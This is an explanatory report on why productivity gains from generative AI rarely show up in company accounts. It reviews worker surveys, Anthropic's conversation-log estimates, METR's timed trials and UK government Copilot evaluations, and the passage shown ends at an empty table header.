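# Measuring the productivity gains from generative AI that never appear as revenue or cost savings

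## Why faster office work can leave no trace in a company's accounts

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, computer code or slides in response to a request, usually typed in ordinary language. Examples include ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which is built into Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Office workers use these tools to analyse data, draft documents and build presentations. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that 80% of respondents felt more productive, while 37% credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit. Productivity gains that don't show up in profit are difficult to measure because saving an hour of work doesn't produce an invoice or receipt.

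The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compiles economic statistics, defines productivity as the volume of output divided by the volume of inputs such as labour and capital. When hours of labour are the only input counted, the ratio is called labour productivity. For a whole economy, this is gross domestic product per hour worked, the headline measure in the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026). A factory manager can use the same formula by counting units per shift.

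Managers have much less to count in knowledge work, where the product is information, advice or a decision. *Frontier Radar #2*, a review of productivity research by the AI news site The Decoder, points out that analysts and lawyers don't produce standard units. Companies often count activity instead, such as emails sent or tickets processed. In a Deloitte survey cited in the review, 60% of executives used such indicators to measure productivity. But extra emails may be worth nothing, so many researchers measure how long it takes to produce a fixed output, such as one memo or one slide deck.

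A company's income statement, also called a profit and loss statement, records amounts of money and has no line for hours. The SEC's *What is an income statement?*, a guide from the US financial regulator, summarizes the statement as revenue minus expenses equals net income. Revenue is the value of what the company sold, and expenses include wages, rent, materials and software. Office salaries usually fall under operating expenses, which the SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) separates from the cost of sales because nobody can link them directly to making a particular product.

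### A slide deck in three hours instead of five

Suppose an analyst on a fixed salary builds one slide deck a week for a management meeting. The deck used to take five hours, and with an AI tool it takes three. The time saving is the time the task would have taken without AI minus the time it took with AI, which here is two hours. This figure is partly an estimate, because nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is how long the same deck would have taken without the tool. If the estimate is right, output per hour on this task has risen by two thirds, from a fifth of a deck to a third.

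Suppose the analyst works at a small company with the figures from the SEC's sample statement, treated as one year's results: revenue of $835,000, cost of goods sold of $250,000, operating expenses of $210,000 and an operating profit of $375,000. Finishing a weekly internal deck much faster doesn't lead customers to buy more, so revenue stays the same, as does the analyst's salary. But Microsoft lists Copilot Business at $21 per user per month, or $252 a year. That raises operating expenses to $210,252 and lowers operating profit to $374,748.

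At a large employer, the same arithmetic produces a large bill. According to *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), one guest at a dinner for human resources executives had inherited $10 million of AI spending with no clear explanation of what it had bought.

The deck improves the company's profit only if the company sells more, buys less or pays for fewer hours of work. The analyst might spend the two hours on a pitch that wins a customer, or take over chart design that the company used to buy from a freelancer. Cutting hours is hard because two hours is only a twentieth of a forty-hour week, too little to eliminate a job. Twenty analysts with two free hours each add up to one full-time job, but the company can cut that job only if a manager can move the remaining work between them. The saving comes more easily where staff earn overtime, or where a colleague is about to leave and the company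 can do without a replacement.

Whether the saved time appears in the accounts depends largely on the contract. If the company had hired a freelancer by the hour to make the deck, the two hours would have come off the next invoice. A consultancy that charges its clients by the hour would instead have two fewer hours to bill. Finishing the deck on Monday afternoon also doesn't speed up a project whose next step is a meeting on Thursday.

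### What the two hours can become

The table lists the possible uses of the time and the route, if any, from each of them to the accounts.

| Use of the two hours | Example | Route to the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| More output | A second deck, or a pitch to another customer | Revenue, if somebody pays for the extra work or it wins a sale |
| Better output | A deeper analysis, with fewer errors | Revenue from customers who stay, or lower costs after a better decision; often months later |
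| Other tasks | Customer calls, training, a backlog of email | Depends on the task; costs fall at once if the company used to pay an outsider or overtime for it |
| Rest | A longer break, a slower afternoon | None directly; perhaps lower hiring costs if fewer people resign |
| Checking and correction | Tracing figures that the tool may have invented | None, except where it prevents an expensive mistake |

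Unlike the other entries in the table, checking and correction use up the saved time before anyone can put it to other use. The net time saving is what remains after subtracting them, along with unused output and extra tasks. The Decoder gives the example of a tool that saves five minutes of writing but causes ten minutes of review. In the deck example, if the analyst's three hours left out checking, the analyst might then spend 90 minutes on it, and a manager another 45 minutes fixing a slide the analyst missed. The two-hour saving would become a 15-minute loss. The analyst might still honestly report a half-hour gain, unaware of the manager's extra work. Such checking is common. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), another consulting firm's report, surveyed 11,749 white-collar workers, and 52% said AI had increased the time they spend reviewing and correcting its output.

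Managers tend to hope that employees will use the time they save to produce more, but extra output is easy to misread. If an employee makes two slide decks instead of one and nobody opens the second, output has doubled but sales have not changed. Better output may well be worth more, but it affects the accounts through someone else's decision. If a clearer chart persuades the board to drop a bad investment, the loss that the company avoided does not appear in the accounts.

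Whether employees put the time they save to good use depends partly on management. An analyst who has one slide deck to deliver and no further instructions has little reason to make another. In BCG's survey, 66% of frontline employees who use AI regularly said their organisation gave them limited or no guidance on what to do with the time they saved, and 58% did not put it into more strategic work.

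### Gains that do get a line

Some uses of AI are easy to find in a company's accounts, most directly when the company sells a new product. The $21 a month that the analyst's employer books as an expense is revenue for Microsoft, and any company that charges customers for an AI feature can see the income in its sales records, though some of it may replace sales of older products.

A cancelled contract is nearly as clear. Finextra's *AI helps Klarna cut marketing agency spend by 25%*, which reproduces Klarna's 2024 announcement, reports that the payments firm cut its spending on outside marketing suppliers by a quarter, saving $4 million a year, and saved another $6 million on producing images. An auditor could check that the invoices stopped or shrank, but AI's share of the savings is Klarna's own estimate. Klarna credited AI with 37% of the savings in its sales and marketing budget, so by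 that estimate most of the reduction had other causes.

The chief executive of Rebel Cheese, a vegan cheese maker in Texas, suspected that shipping partners were overcharging the company, and built an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, to compare invoices line by line with the contract. The company told Fortune (2026) that the agent had saved it $400,000 in one year. The saving came from finding payments the company could stop making, and had little to do with saving time.

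In all these cases, unlike that of the deck, the amount of money entering or leaving the company changed. When a salaried analyst saves an hour, the accounts stay the same until somebody changes what the company sells, buys or pays its staff.

Generative AI can also save a company money by letting it avoid a purchase. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because staff could build it themselves with AI coding tools. The benefit may be large, but a company's accounts don't record software it didn't buy. Measuring the saving requires estimating the price the company would have paid, then subtracting the cost of building and maintaining the substitute. Slower budget growth poses the same problem, because it is a saving only if the budget would otherwise have grown faster. Forrester's *As AI Use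 Expands, B2B Marketers Become More Selective About Agency Spend* reports that the share of marketers expecting to increase their overall agency budget fell by 13 percentage points between 2025 and 2026, as AI let teams bring more work in-house, and that nearly half expected flat spending.

### Three explanations for a missing trace

When workers report working faster but the accounts show no change, the gain may never have existed, people may have taken it in a form other than money, or it may not have reached the accounts yet. All three explanations can be true within one company, or even of one analyst, but each calls for a different response and different supporting evidence.

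There is no gain if the worker misjudged the time, if checking the output took up the time saved, or if the faster work was not worth doing. A researcher can test for a gain by randomly assigning workers to use the tool or go without, then timing the whole job, including colleagues' corrections. If the job takes as long or longer with AI, at equal quality, there is no gain for that task. Workers' own estimates cannot show this, because they rely on the judgement being tested.

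Evidence that the gain takes another form comes from a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), which asked separately about hours and output. People who had used generative AI in the previous week reported working 3.8% less time on average, but those who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gain mainly as on-the-job leisure, meaning paid time at work not spent working. They reason that many salaried jobs have a fixed output quota, which workers gain nothing by exceeding. Larger time savings also went with greater job satisfaction, even among people with the same change in output, as one would expect if the benefit went to the worker.

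This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than it looks. Both figures are workers' own estimates, and errors in such estimates push a correlation towards zero whatever the true relationship. A near-zero result could therefore also mean that some of the reported savings never happened, which is the first explanation. The share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which accounts for just part of the reported saving. *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a survey in which heavy AI users spent as much as 90 minutes more a day at work, which is evidence against the idea that workers use the saved time to rest. But AI may not have caused the extra 90 minutes, because busy people may use it more often (Suh and Oh found that longer weekly hours went with higher adoption). Records of hours actually worked, from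 before and after each person started using AI, would be far better evidence than either survey.

The argument for delay has a famous precedent. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in *We'd better watch out*, published in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox, and economists debated rival explanations for years. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) examined one explanation, that computers were not really everywhere because they made up a small share of the economy's capital. American productivity growth picked up in the 1990s. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson see AI as a repeat of the paradox, and argue that optimism about a technology and disappointing statistics can both be justified while an economy reorganises around it.

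A company's gains from generative AI may be delayed while staff learn the tool, managers redesign procedures, and the technology department connects it to the company's data. During this period, measured productivity may stall or even fall before it rises, a path that economists call a J-curve. The OECD adds that company balance sheets and national accounts imperfectly capture spending on training and new procedures. Some of this early spending may therefore look like waste when it is actually investment.

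Delay can excuse any disappointing result, so it is a useful explanation only if it predicts something, for instance that companies that redesign their work around AI will see results before companies that only hand out licences. BCG's survey fits that prediction. In it, 67% of respondents at companies redesigning work or building new products with AI saw measurable business improvement, against 43% at companies that had only deployed tools. But these are opinions collected at one moment, and well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money. Kim, in *Bank of Korea report*, quotes South Korea's central bank as saying that AI is at an efficiency stage and has yet to reach a productivity stage. Showing that the second stage follows would require repeated measurements of the same workers and companies.

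For the weekly deck, a company with enough analysts could run much of the test itself. It would randomly choose which teams get the tool, time each deck until the last correction, have someone grade the decks without knowing which involved AI, and record what the analysts did next. Then it would track sales, outside spending and staffing in both groups for a year or two. A real effect might still be too small to see. If one employee in ten saves two hours a week, the company has freed half of one per cent of its paid hours, and losing a single customer can reduce revenue by more than that.

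## What workers say about the time they save

Economists can't time the office work of a whole country the way a company can time its own staff making slide decks, so to get a national figure they ask workers how much time AI saved them. These self-reports are the workers' own estimates, not recorded times.

### How an answer becomes a percentage

Since November 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked American workers how much time generative AI saves them. They use the Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative online survey of people aged 18 to 64, and give the wording in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. People who used generative AI for their job in the past week first state how many hours they worked. The economists then ask them to "imagine that LAST WEEK you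 did not have access to Generative AI" and say how many more hours they would have needed to get the same work done.

In November 2024, 33.0% of workers who had used generative AI that week chose the survey band for saving an hour or less, 26.4% chose two hours, 20.1% chose three, and 20.5% chose four or more. Daily users were about three times as likely to choose the top band as people who had used AI on only one day that week.

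The economists divide the extra hours each user says they would have needed without AI by the hours that person worked. Someone who worked 40 hours and would have needed two more has saved 5%. Users saved an average of 5.4%, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. For the whole workforce, the economists count everyone who didn't use AI as saving nothing, which lowers the average to 1.4% of all hours worked. Because the figure for users is nearly four times the figure for all workers, readers can't interpret a quoted percentage without knowing which group it covers.

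*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, gives the figure for all workers every quarter. It passed 1.8% in the spring of 2025, fell slightly that summer, and reached 2.0% at the end of the year. In the second quarter of 2026, the latest available, it was 2.2%, almost unchanged from the quarter before. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, and that they used it in 6.3% of all work hours.

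Dividing 2.2% by 39.2% suggests that AI users save roughly 5.6% of their hours on average, or about two and a quarter hours in a 40-hour week, assuming that they work average hours. The same calculation with the original 2024 figures (1.4% of all hours, and 21.8% of workers using AI in a given week) gives 6.4%, one percentage point above the 5.4% that the economists calculated person by person. The 5.6% could easily be too high by a similar amount.

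The time saved per user seems to have barely changed in a year and a half, which is surprising given how much the tools improved. The national total rose by about half, mainly because more people used AI. Newer users may be more casual and pull the average down. The survey's answer bands may also hide some of the improvement, since a worker who used to save five hours and now saves fifteen gives the same answer both times.

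The average depends a good deal on how much time people in the top band saved, because that band has no upper limit. If everyone in it in November 2024 had saved exactly four hours, and everyone in the bottom band half an hour, the average user would have saved 2.1 hours. If those in the top band had saved eight hours each, the average would have been 2.9 hours.

If workers spent 6.3 of every 100 hours using AI and saved 2.2 hours, they used those 6.3 hours to do work that would have taken 8.5 hours without it. They therefore did about 1.35 hours' worth of work in each hour with AI. The St. Louis Fed post gives a similar estimate for 2024, that workers were 33% more productive in each hour they used AI.

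### Who reports saving time

Savings follow use. The table gives the highest and lowest groups in the St. Louis Fed's 2024 results.

| Group | Work hours spent using generative AI | Work hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematics occupations | nearly 12% | 2.5% |
| Personal service occupations | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Information services industry | 14.0% | 2.6% |
| Leisure, accommodation and other services | 2.3% | 0.6% |

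Across occupations, spending ten percentage points more time using AI was associated with 1.7 points more time saved. The industry ranking has held up since. Poleg's *Where Generative AI Saves Time, by Industry* averages three quarters of tracker data through the second quarter of 2026. Workers in information, company management, professional services and finance reported saving 3% to 4% of their hours, while those in hospitality, mining, utilities and public administration reported saving around 1%.

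Poleg averages the quarters because the groups are small. One industry's figure fell from 2.3% to 0.7% within a year, which Poleg attributes to sampling noise. Business and financial operations, the occupations closest to the analyst with the slide deck, show similar swings. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* series, their saving was 2.0%, 1.5%, then 1.8% in three consecutive quarters, which is too erratic to treat as a trend.

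According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but fewer than 3% of individual job tasks have at least half of workers using it. An occupation's average time savings therefore combine a few tasks that AI speeds up with many that it doesn't affect.

Averages also hide how unevenly the savings are spread across workers. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. A third of them used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. But the 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. The tracker groups these people together in its top band. Among AI users, 83% of those whose employer had formally trained them saved an hour or more, compared with 67% of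 the rest. Training may have increased the savings, or employers may choose to train the people with the most to gain.

The sample came from online panels, not a random draw, so Lazer and colleagues weighted it to match the population by age, education and other traits. Weighting can't correct for a panel whose members are keener on technology than other people of the same age and education. The concentration of savings at the top is still plausible, because some people use these tools much more than others.

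### What other surveys find

In March 2026 the US Census Bureau asked much the same question as the tracker but offered more answer options. Its *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that, among people who had used AI at work that week, 25% said it saved them less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four, and 15% more than four. Another 10% said it saved no time, and 3% said their work took longer.

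The tracker has no suitable answer for workers whom AI slowed down, because its lowest band is less than one additional hour. Leaving them out makes little difference to the average, since 3% of users losing two hours each would lower it by only a few minutes a week. The omission matters more to anyone who wants to know which workers AI slows down. The Census Bureau also used a broader definition of AI that includes voice recognition and machine learning, so its users are a slightly different group.

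Average time savings are lower in other countries. Suh and Oh found an average of 3.8% among Korean users, and the average in a Danish survey was about 3%. In all of these surveys, the typical saving is a few hours a week or less.

Executives report saving much more time than other workers do. Section, a company that sells AI training, surveyed 5,000 knowledge workers in the United States, Canada and Britain in the autumn of 2025. EMARKETER's *Most employees using AI are saving less than half a workday* reports that 68% of the employees who used AI saved four hours a week or less. According to People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs*, 19% of the executives surveyed said AI saved them more than 12 hours a week, compared with only 2% of non-managers, and 40% of non-managers said it saved them no time.

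Some of this gap may be real. Executives spend much of their day reading reports and writing messages, which AI handles well, and they can have someone else check the output. When an executive sends out a memo that AI drafted badly, their staff lose time dealing with it. Executives who approved the purchase also have a reason to think it was a good one.

But 12 hours is a lot compared with the time executives spend using AI. People Matters also describes a separate survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, who used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average. To save 12 hours in that time, they would have to do 13.5 hours of work in 1.5, nine times the normal speed. The executives who claim the largest savings may well use AI far more than their peers. In that case, their experience is a poor guide to how much time other executives save, and a worse guide to how much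 their staff save. A chief executive who budgets as if everyone saves 12 hours will be counting on time that most employees say they don't save.

### Estimates from conversation logs

AI companies can estimate time savings from records of how people use their products, without asking the users. The best-documented attempt is *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) by Anthropic, which develops and sells Claude. Its researchers sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate, for each one, how long a competent professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had spent with it. The share of time saved is the difference between the two estimates divided by the first.

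By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and using Claude cut that by about 80%. The saving was 87% for writing invoices, memos and similar documents, and about 95% for compiling information from reports, but only 20% for checking diagnostic images. In the most extreme cases, users took 11 minutes to finish curriculum development work that Claude estimated would have taken four and a half hours without AI.

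Anthropic's average saving of 80% means that one hour with AI does the work of five hours without it. The answers in the national tracker imply a ratio of 1.35 to one. The analyst's five-hour slide deck would take one hour at Anthropic's average and about three hours and 40 minutes at the tracker's ratio.

Much of the difference probably comes from work done outside the chat window. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't account for the time people spend checking or polishing Claude's work afterwards. If somebody gets a draft in five minutes and then spends an hour correcting it in Word, the logs include only the five minutes, and any estimate Claude makes of the rest is a guess. People also tend to use Claude for tasks they expect it to do well, so the sample leaves out work they never considered using it for.

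To test the estimates, the researchers first reworded the instructions. Claude's answers stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, which shows that the method is stable but not that it is accurate. They then compared Claude's estimates with the recorded times for 1,000 software tasks. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking from shortest to longest, Claude scored 0.44 and the developers' own advance estimates scored 0.50, a respectable result for Claude given that it saw only a title and a short description of each task. But this comparison tested only the estimates of how long work takes people. It did not test the other half of the calculation, the time users spend when they work with Claude. Claude also tended to overestimate short tasks, which would exaggerate the time saved on them.

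Anthropic used the task estimates to calculate that current models could raise American labour productivity growth by 1.8% a year for a decade, assuming the whole economy adopts them. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a blog post by a company that sells AI services, reports that Anthropic later lowered this to about 1.0 percentage point to allow for tasks on which the model is unreliable. This correction removed nearly half of the gain, and it did not account for time spent checking the work that succeeded.

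OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took its headline figure from a survey of 9,000 workers at nearly 100 companies. Users of its business product reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to *OpenAI claims generative AI saves knowledge workers 40 to 80 minutes* (2025). Over five days that comes to between three hours 20 minutes and five hours, roughly double the tracker's average for users. The higher figure is unsurprising, because the respondents worked for companies that had paid for the product and OpenAI itself commissioned the survey.

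OpenAI could also compare the answers with its usage records, which measure use of its advanced features in credits. The Decoder reports that people who said they saved more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits as people who reported no saving. The records can't show whether this heavier use saved them the time they reported.

### Where the answers can go wrong

Hardly anyone times their own work, so a worker who answers the tracker's question has to remember a week of scattered AI use. A report finished in ten minutes is easier to remember than four small requests that produced nothing useful. Rounding adds more error. The average user saves a little over two hours, so an answer that is off by half an hour is off by nearly a quarter. These errors cancel out if people round up as often as down, but a 20-minute saving may feel like an hour to someone who enjoys using the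 tool.

It is even harder for workers to estimate how long their week's work would have taken without AI. Even people who think about this question professionally struggle with it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April 2026, and asked several differently worded questions about how AI had changed the value of their work. Two of the questions should have produced equivalent answers, but METR was surprised to find that the answers clearly differed. The St. Louis Fed economists had a related problem, and revised their 2024 results because they had changed the order of the questions.

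Enthusiasm for generative AI leads workers to overstate the time it saves them. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) found that about 95% of surveyed software professionals felt more productive with generative AI, but warned that optimism and the wish to give a socially acceptable reply can bias such answers. Reporting no savings is awkward at a company whose management has just announced an AI strategy. Workers also have some reason to understate their savings, since reporting five saved hours may bring them five more hours of work. An anonymous national survey should suffer less from both problems than an employer's questionnaire.

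If these biases stayed the same over time and across jobs, the tracker could get the level of savings wrong and still support comparisons, such as that finance workers save more time than hotel workers. But nobody knows whether the biases are that stable, and a wave of excitement about AI could raise the reported savings without any change in the work.

#### Tasks that nobody would have done by hand

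Workers can give misleading answers about the time they save even when they remember everything correctly. Suppose an analyst spends one hour using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken nine hours by hand. Asked how much longer the same week's work would have taken without AI, the analyst truthfully answers eight hours. But the dashboard is a novel task, one the analyst did only because AI was available, and it made the working week an hour longer. The company's gain is the value of the dashboard minus the cost of an hour of the analyst's time, which may be far less than eight hours' pay.

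In the OpenAI survey, 75% of users said they could now do tasks they couldn't do before, such as programming and spreadsheet analysis. The tracker's question counts all such work at the full time it would have taken by hand.

METR asked workers separately how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR had expected this gap, because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do but not very important. These numbers deserve little weight. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and most of them were technical workers with an interest in AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold rise in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

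### What happened when METR timed the work

METR has also compared what people believed with what a trial measured. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, and the developers recorded how long the work took. In an update on the trial, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points on average, so they believed it had made them roughly a fifth faster.

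This trial is the best-known reason to distrust self-reports. The tracker's responses imply that AI cut the time respondents spent on the work they used it for by about a quarter (2.2 hours out of 8.5). If they misjudged by 40 points, as the developers did, that saving would actually be a loss. But it would be wrong to subtract 40 points from every survey, because the trial covered 16 programmers working on code they knew extremely well, with tools that are now far out of date. An office worker summarising an unfamiliar report is in a different position.

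METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR considers even these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did withheld tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. These were the tasks on which AI saves the most time. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI even less attractive. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard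 to say how long each task had taken.

Surveys are likely to exaggerate the gain, while a trial like this one is likely to miss part of it. METR notes that surveys have generally produced higher figures than experiments, and that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when the tools were better. Better tools may therefore explain some of the gap.

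A newer design doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot from November 2026, every participant had eight hours to speed up the same piece of software. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, participants couldn't inflate the result by taking on extra work or skipping the tedious parts, and they didn't have to guess how long the work would have taken otherwise. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't estimate how long the job would have taken without AI.

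## What workplace trials find for drafting, analysis and slides

The largest trials of generative AI for writing briefings, analysing spreadsheets and building slides come from the British government, which gave thousands of civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot in the autumn of 2024. A cross-government evaluation found a saving of 26 minutes a day, the Department for Work and Pensions found 19 minutes a day, and the Department for Business and Trade published hours saved per task. These figures can't be compared directly because each measures something different.

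### The cross-government trial

In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 staff from 12 organisations, including the tax authority and the Welsh Government, had Copilot for three months. Towards the end, 7,115 of them estimated in a survey how much time it saved them on an average day, choosing from bands that ran from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The evaluators calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, using the midpoint of each band and 60 minutes for the top one.

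Over a five-day week, that is two hours and ten minutes, almost exactly what the average AI user reported in the American tracker in 2024. Both figures are self-reported, so they could share the same errors. Nobody timed the civil servants' work, and the trial had no comparison group of colleagues without Copilot.

Respondents also used Copilot more than other licence holders did. Only 2% had never used it, while about 20% of all licence holders were inactive in a typical month, according to usage records. If inactive licence holders saved no time and all active ones saved as much as the active respondents, the average saving per government licence would be about 21 minutes.

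Respondents reported saving the most time on drafting documents (24 minutes), followed by creating presentations (19 minutes) and jobs such as scheduling meetings (9 minutes). The figure for presentations calls for caution because relatively few licence holders used Copilot in PowerPoint. At its peak, use was 24% in PowerPoint and 23% in Excel, compared with 71% in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software. The Government Digital Service interprets the low use as room for further savings, but it could equally mean that many people tried Copilot on a slide deck and gave up.

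### Comparing users with colleagues

Unlike the cross-government survey, the trial at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's benefits system, had a comparison group. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence about how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails, searching for information and producing written material. Making slides was not one of the tasks. The colleagues' answers were used to estimate how long the tasks take without Copilot, so users didn't have to imagine a day without it.

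Comparing users with non-users works only if the two groups are otherwise similar, and they weren't. The department gave out licences on a first-come, first-served basis, often after a manager or colleague had put somebody forward, so users were much keener on AI than non-users. The evaluators tried to correct for this with regression, which in effect compares users with non-users of the same grade, age, job and so on. Before any adjustment, users spent 10 minutes less. Adjusting for grade, age, gender, job and health changed the figure only to 11 or 12, but also adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19.

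They explain the jump by suggesting that people keen on AI would spend longer on these tasks anyway, for example because they enjoy refining an email, so the raw comparison understates Copilot's effect. That may be right, but the department measured interest in AI near the end of the trial, when a good experience with Copilot could have changed how interested people remembered being at the start. About 40% of the 19-minute estimate depends on the adjustment for interest in AI.

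The 19 minutes may also not be a daily total. The evaluators defined their outcome as an average across the eight tasks, and they also estimated the saving on each one: 26 minutes for searching, 25 for email, 24 for summarising, 20 for written material, 19 for scheduling, 17 for checking one's own writing, 15 for data analysis or coding, and 9 for meeting notes. These average 19.4 minutes and add up to 155. Taken literally, the figures mean that Copilot saves an average of 19 minutes on each task and more than two and a half hours a day. That is hard to believe, since only about 30% of the same users said, when asked directly, that Copilot saved them more than an hour a day.

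Staff gave rough answers, choosing from six time bands, and the evaluators recorded the bottom of each band, so 15 to 30 minutes became 15. The result is decent evidence that Copilot users spend less time on routine writing and searching than similar colleagues, but poor evidence of how much less. The difference between 19 and 26 minutes doesn't show that a proper comparison group removes a quarter of the gain.

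### Correcting for work that nobody needed

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by the Department for Business and Trade, examined whether the tasks were worth counting, which the other two evaluations had not done. The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Licence holders kept a diary for a week in November 2024. The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%, and volunteers wrote 82% of them.

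For each use of Copilot, the diary asked how many hours the task took, how many it would have taken without Copilot, whether the person used the output, and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence. The department then calculated the saving as follows:

1. Subtract the hours the task took with Copilot from the estimated hours without it.
2. If the person did not use Copilot's output, discard that result and count the hours taken as a loss.
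3. If the person did the task only because they had Copilot (a novel task), also count the hours taken as a loss.
4. Average the results for each type of task.

The department also removed entries that looked like mistakes, such as minutes entered as hours. The table gives the average hours saved per task at each stage.

| Task | Diary entries | Before correction | After removing unused output | After also removing novel tasks |
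|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 78 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The saving from drafting barely changes, presumably because civil servants have to write briefings with or without Copilot and mostly keep what it drafts. Data analysis starts with a larger saving but loses 70% of it, nearly all at the last stage, which excludes analyses people would not otherwise have run. Presentations lose most of their saving at the stage before, which excludes slides people made with Copilot but didn't use.

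For each novel task, the correction replaces "hours without Copilot minus hours with it" with "minus the hours with it", which subtracts the hours the task would have taken by hand. The drop from 1.7 to 0.6 hours in data analysis therefore means that novel analyses accounted for an average of 1.1 hours of imagined manual work per diary entry. If a typical novel analysis would have taken five hours by hand, a little over one entry in five was novel. The average is also sensitive to single entries, because with only 47 of them, one novel analysis that would have taken ten hours by hand lowers it by 0.2 hours.

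#### What a novel task is worth

Suppose a trade official spends an hour using Copilot to break down export figures by region. The task would have taken three hours by hand, and the official would not have done it without Copilot. The correction changes the result from two hours saved to one hour lost.

The loss of one hour is correct as a record of working time, because the official would have spent no time on the breakdown without Copilot. But it does not count any benefit from having the breakdown.

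The gain depends on how much the breakdown is worth to the department, measured in hours of the official's other work. A breakdown worth three hours gives a gain of two hours, one worth two hours gives a gain of one, and one worth one hour breaks even. If nobody ever uses the breakdown, the result is a loss of one hour.

The official's own choices narrow the range. Someone who would spend one hour on a breakdown, but not three, presumably thinks it is worth between one and three hours of work. If that is right, the true gain is between zero and two hours, and the corrected figure understates it. But the official may have misjudged the value, because people with a new licence try things out to see what happens, and the official doesn't pay for the hour. Some novel tasks were surely worth less than the time they took.

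The last two columns of the table can therefore serve as rough limits on the time saved. For data analysis, Copilot saved 0.6 hours per task if novel tasks were worthless, and 1.7 hours if each was worth the time it would have taken by hand. The true saving could be almost anywhere in between, so we learn little from the diaries about how much Copilot helps with analysis. The range for drafting is only 1.3 to 1.4 hours. For presentations it is zero to 0.3 hours, so the saving is under 20 minutes even when new decks are valued most generously.

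People recorded in the diary how important each task was to their role. The correction doesn't use these answers, which could have narrowed the range for analysis. Asking the recipients a month later whether they had opened the analysis or acted on it would have been even better.

Some of the diary's wording may also have made the correction too severe. The diary asked whether people would have done the task "this week" without Copilot, so a report brought forward from the following week counts as novel, even though Copilot saved time on it. Treating time spent on unused output as lost makes sense if someone spends half an hour on a Copilot draft, throws it away and starts again. But the diary asked how long the task took to complete, so anyone who included the time spent redoing the work by hand would have overstated the loss.

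### Watching people use Excel and PowerPoint

As well as using the diaries, the department watched 11 people work on short invented tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Three people from each group analysed a dataset in Excel and presented the results on a PowerPoint slide for senior staff. The other five people summarised a pair of reports and wrote an email about them. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot then scored the work from 1 to 5.

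| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
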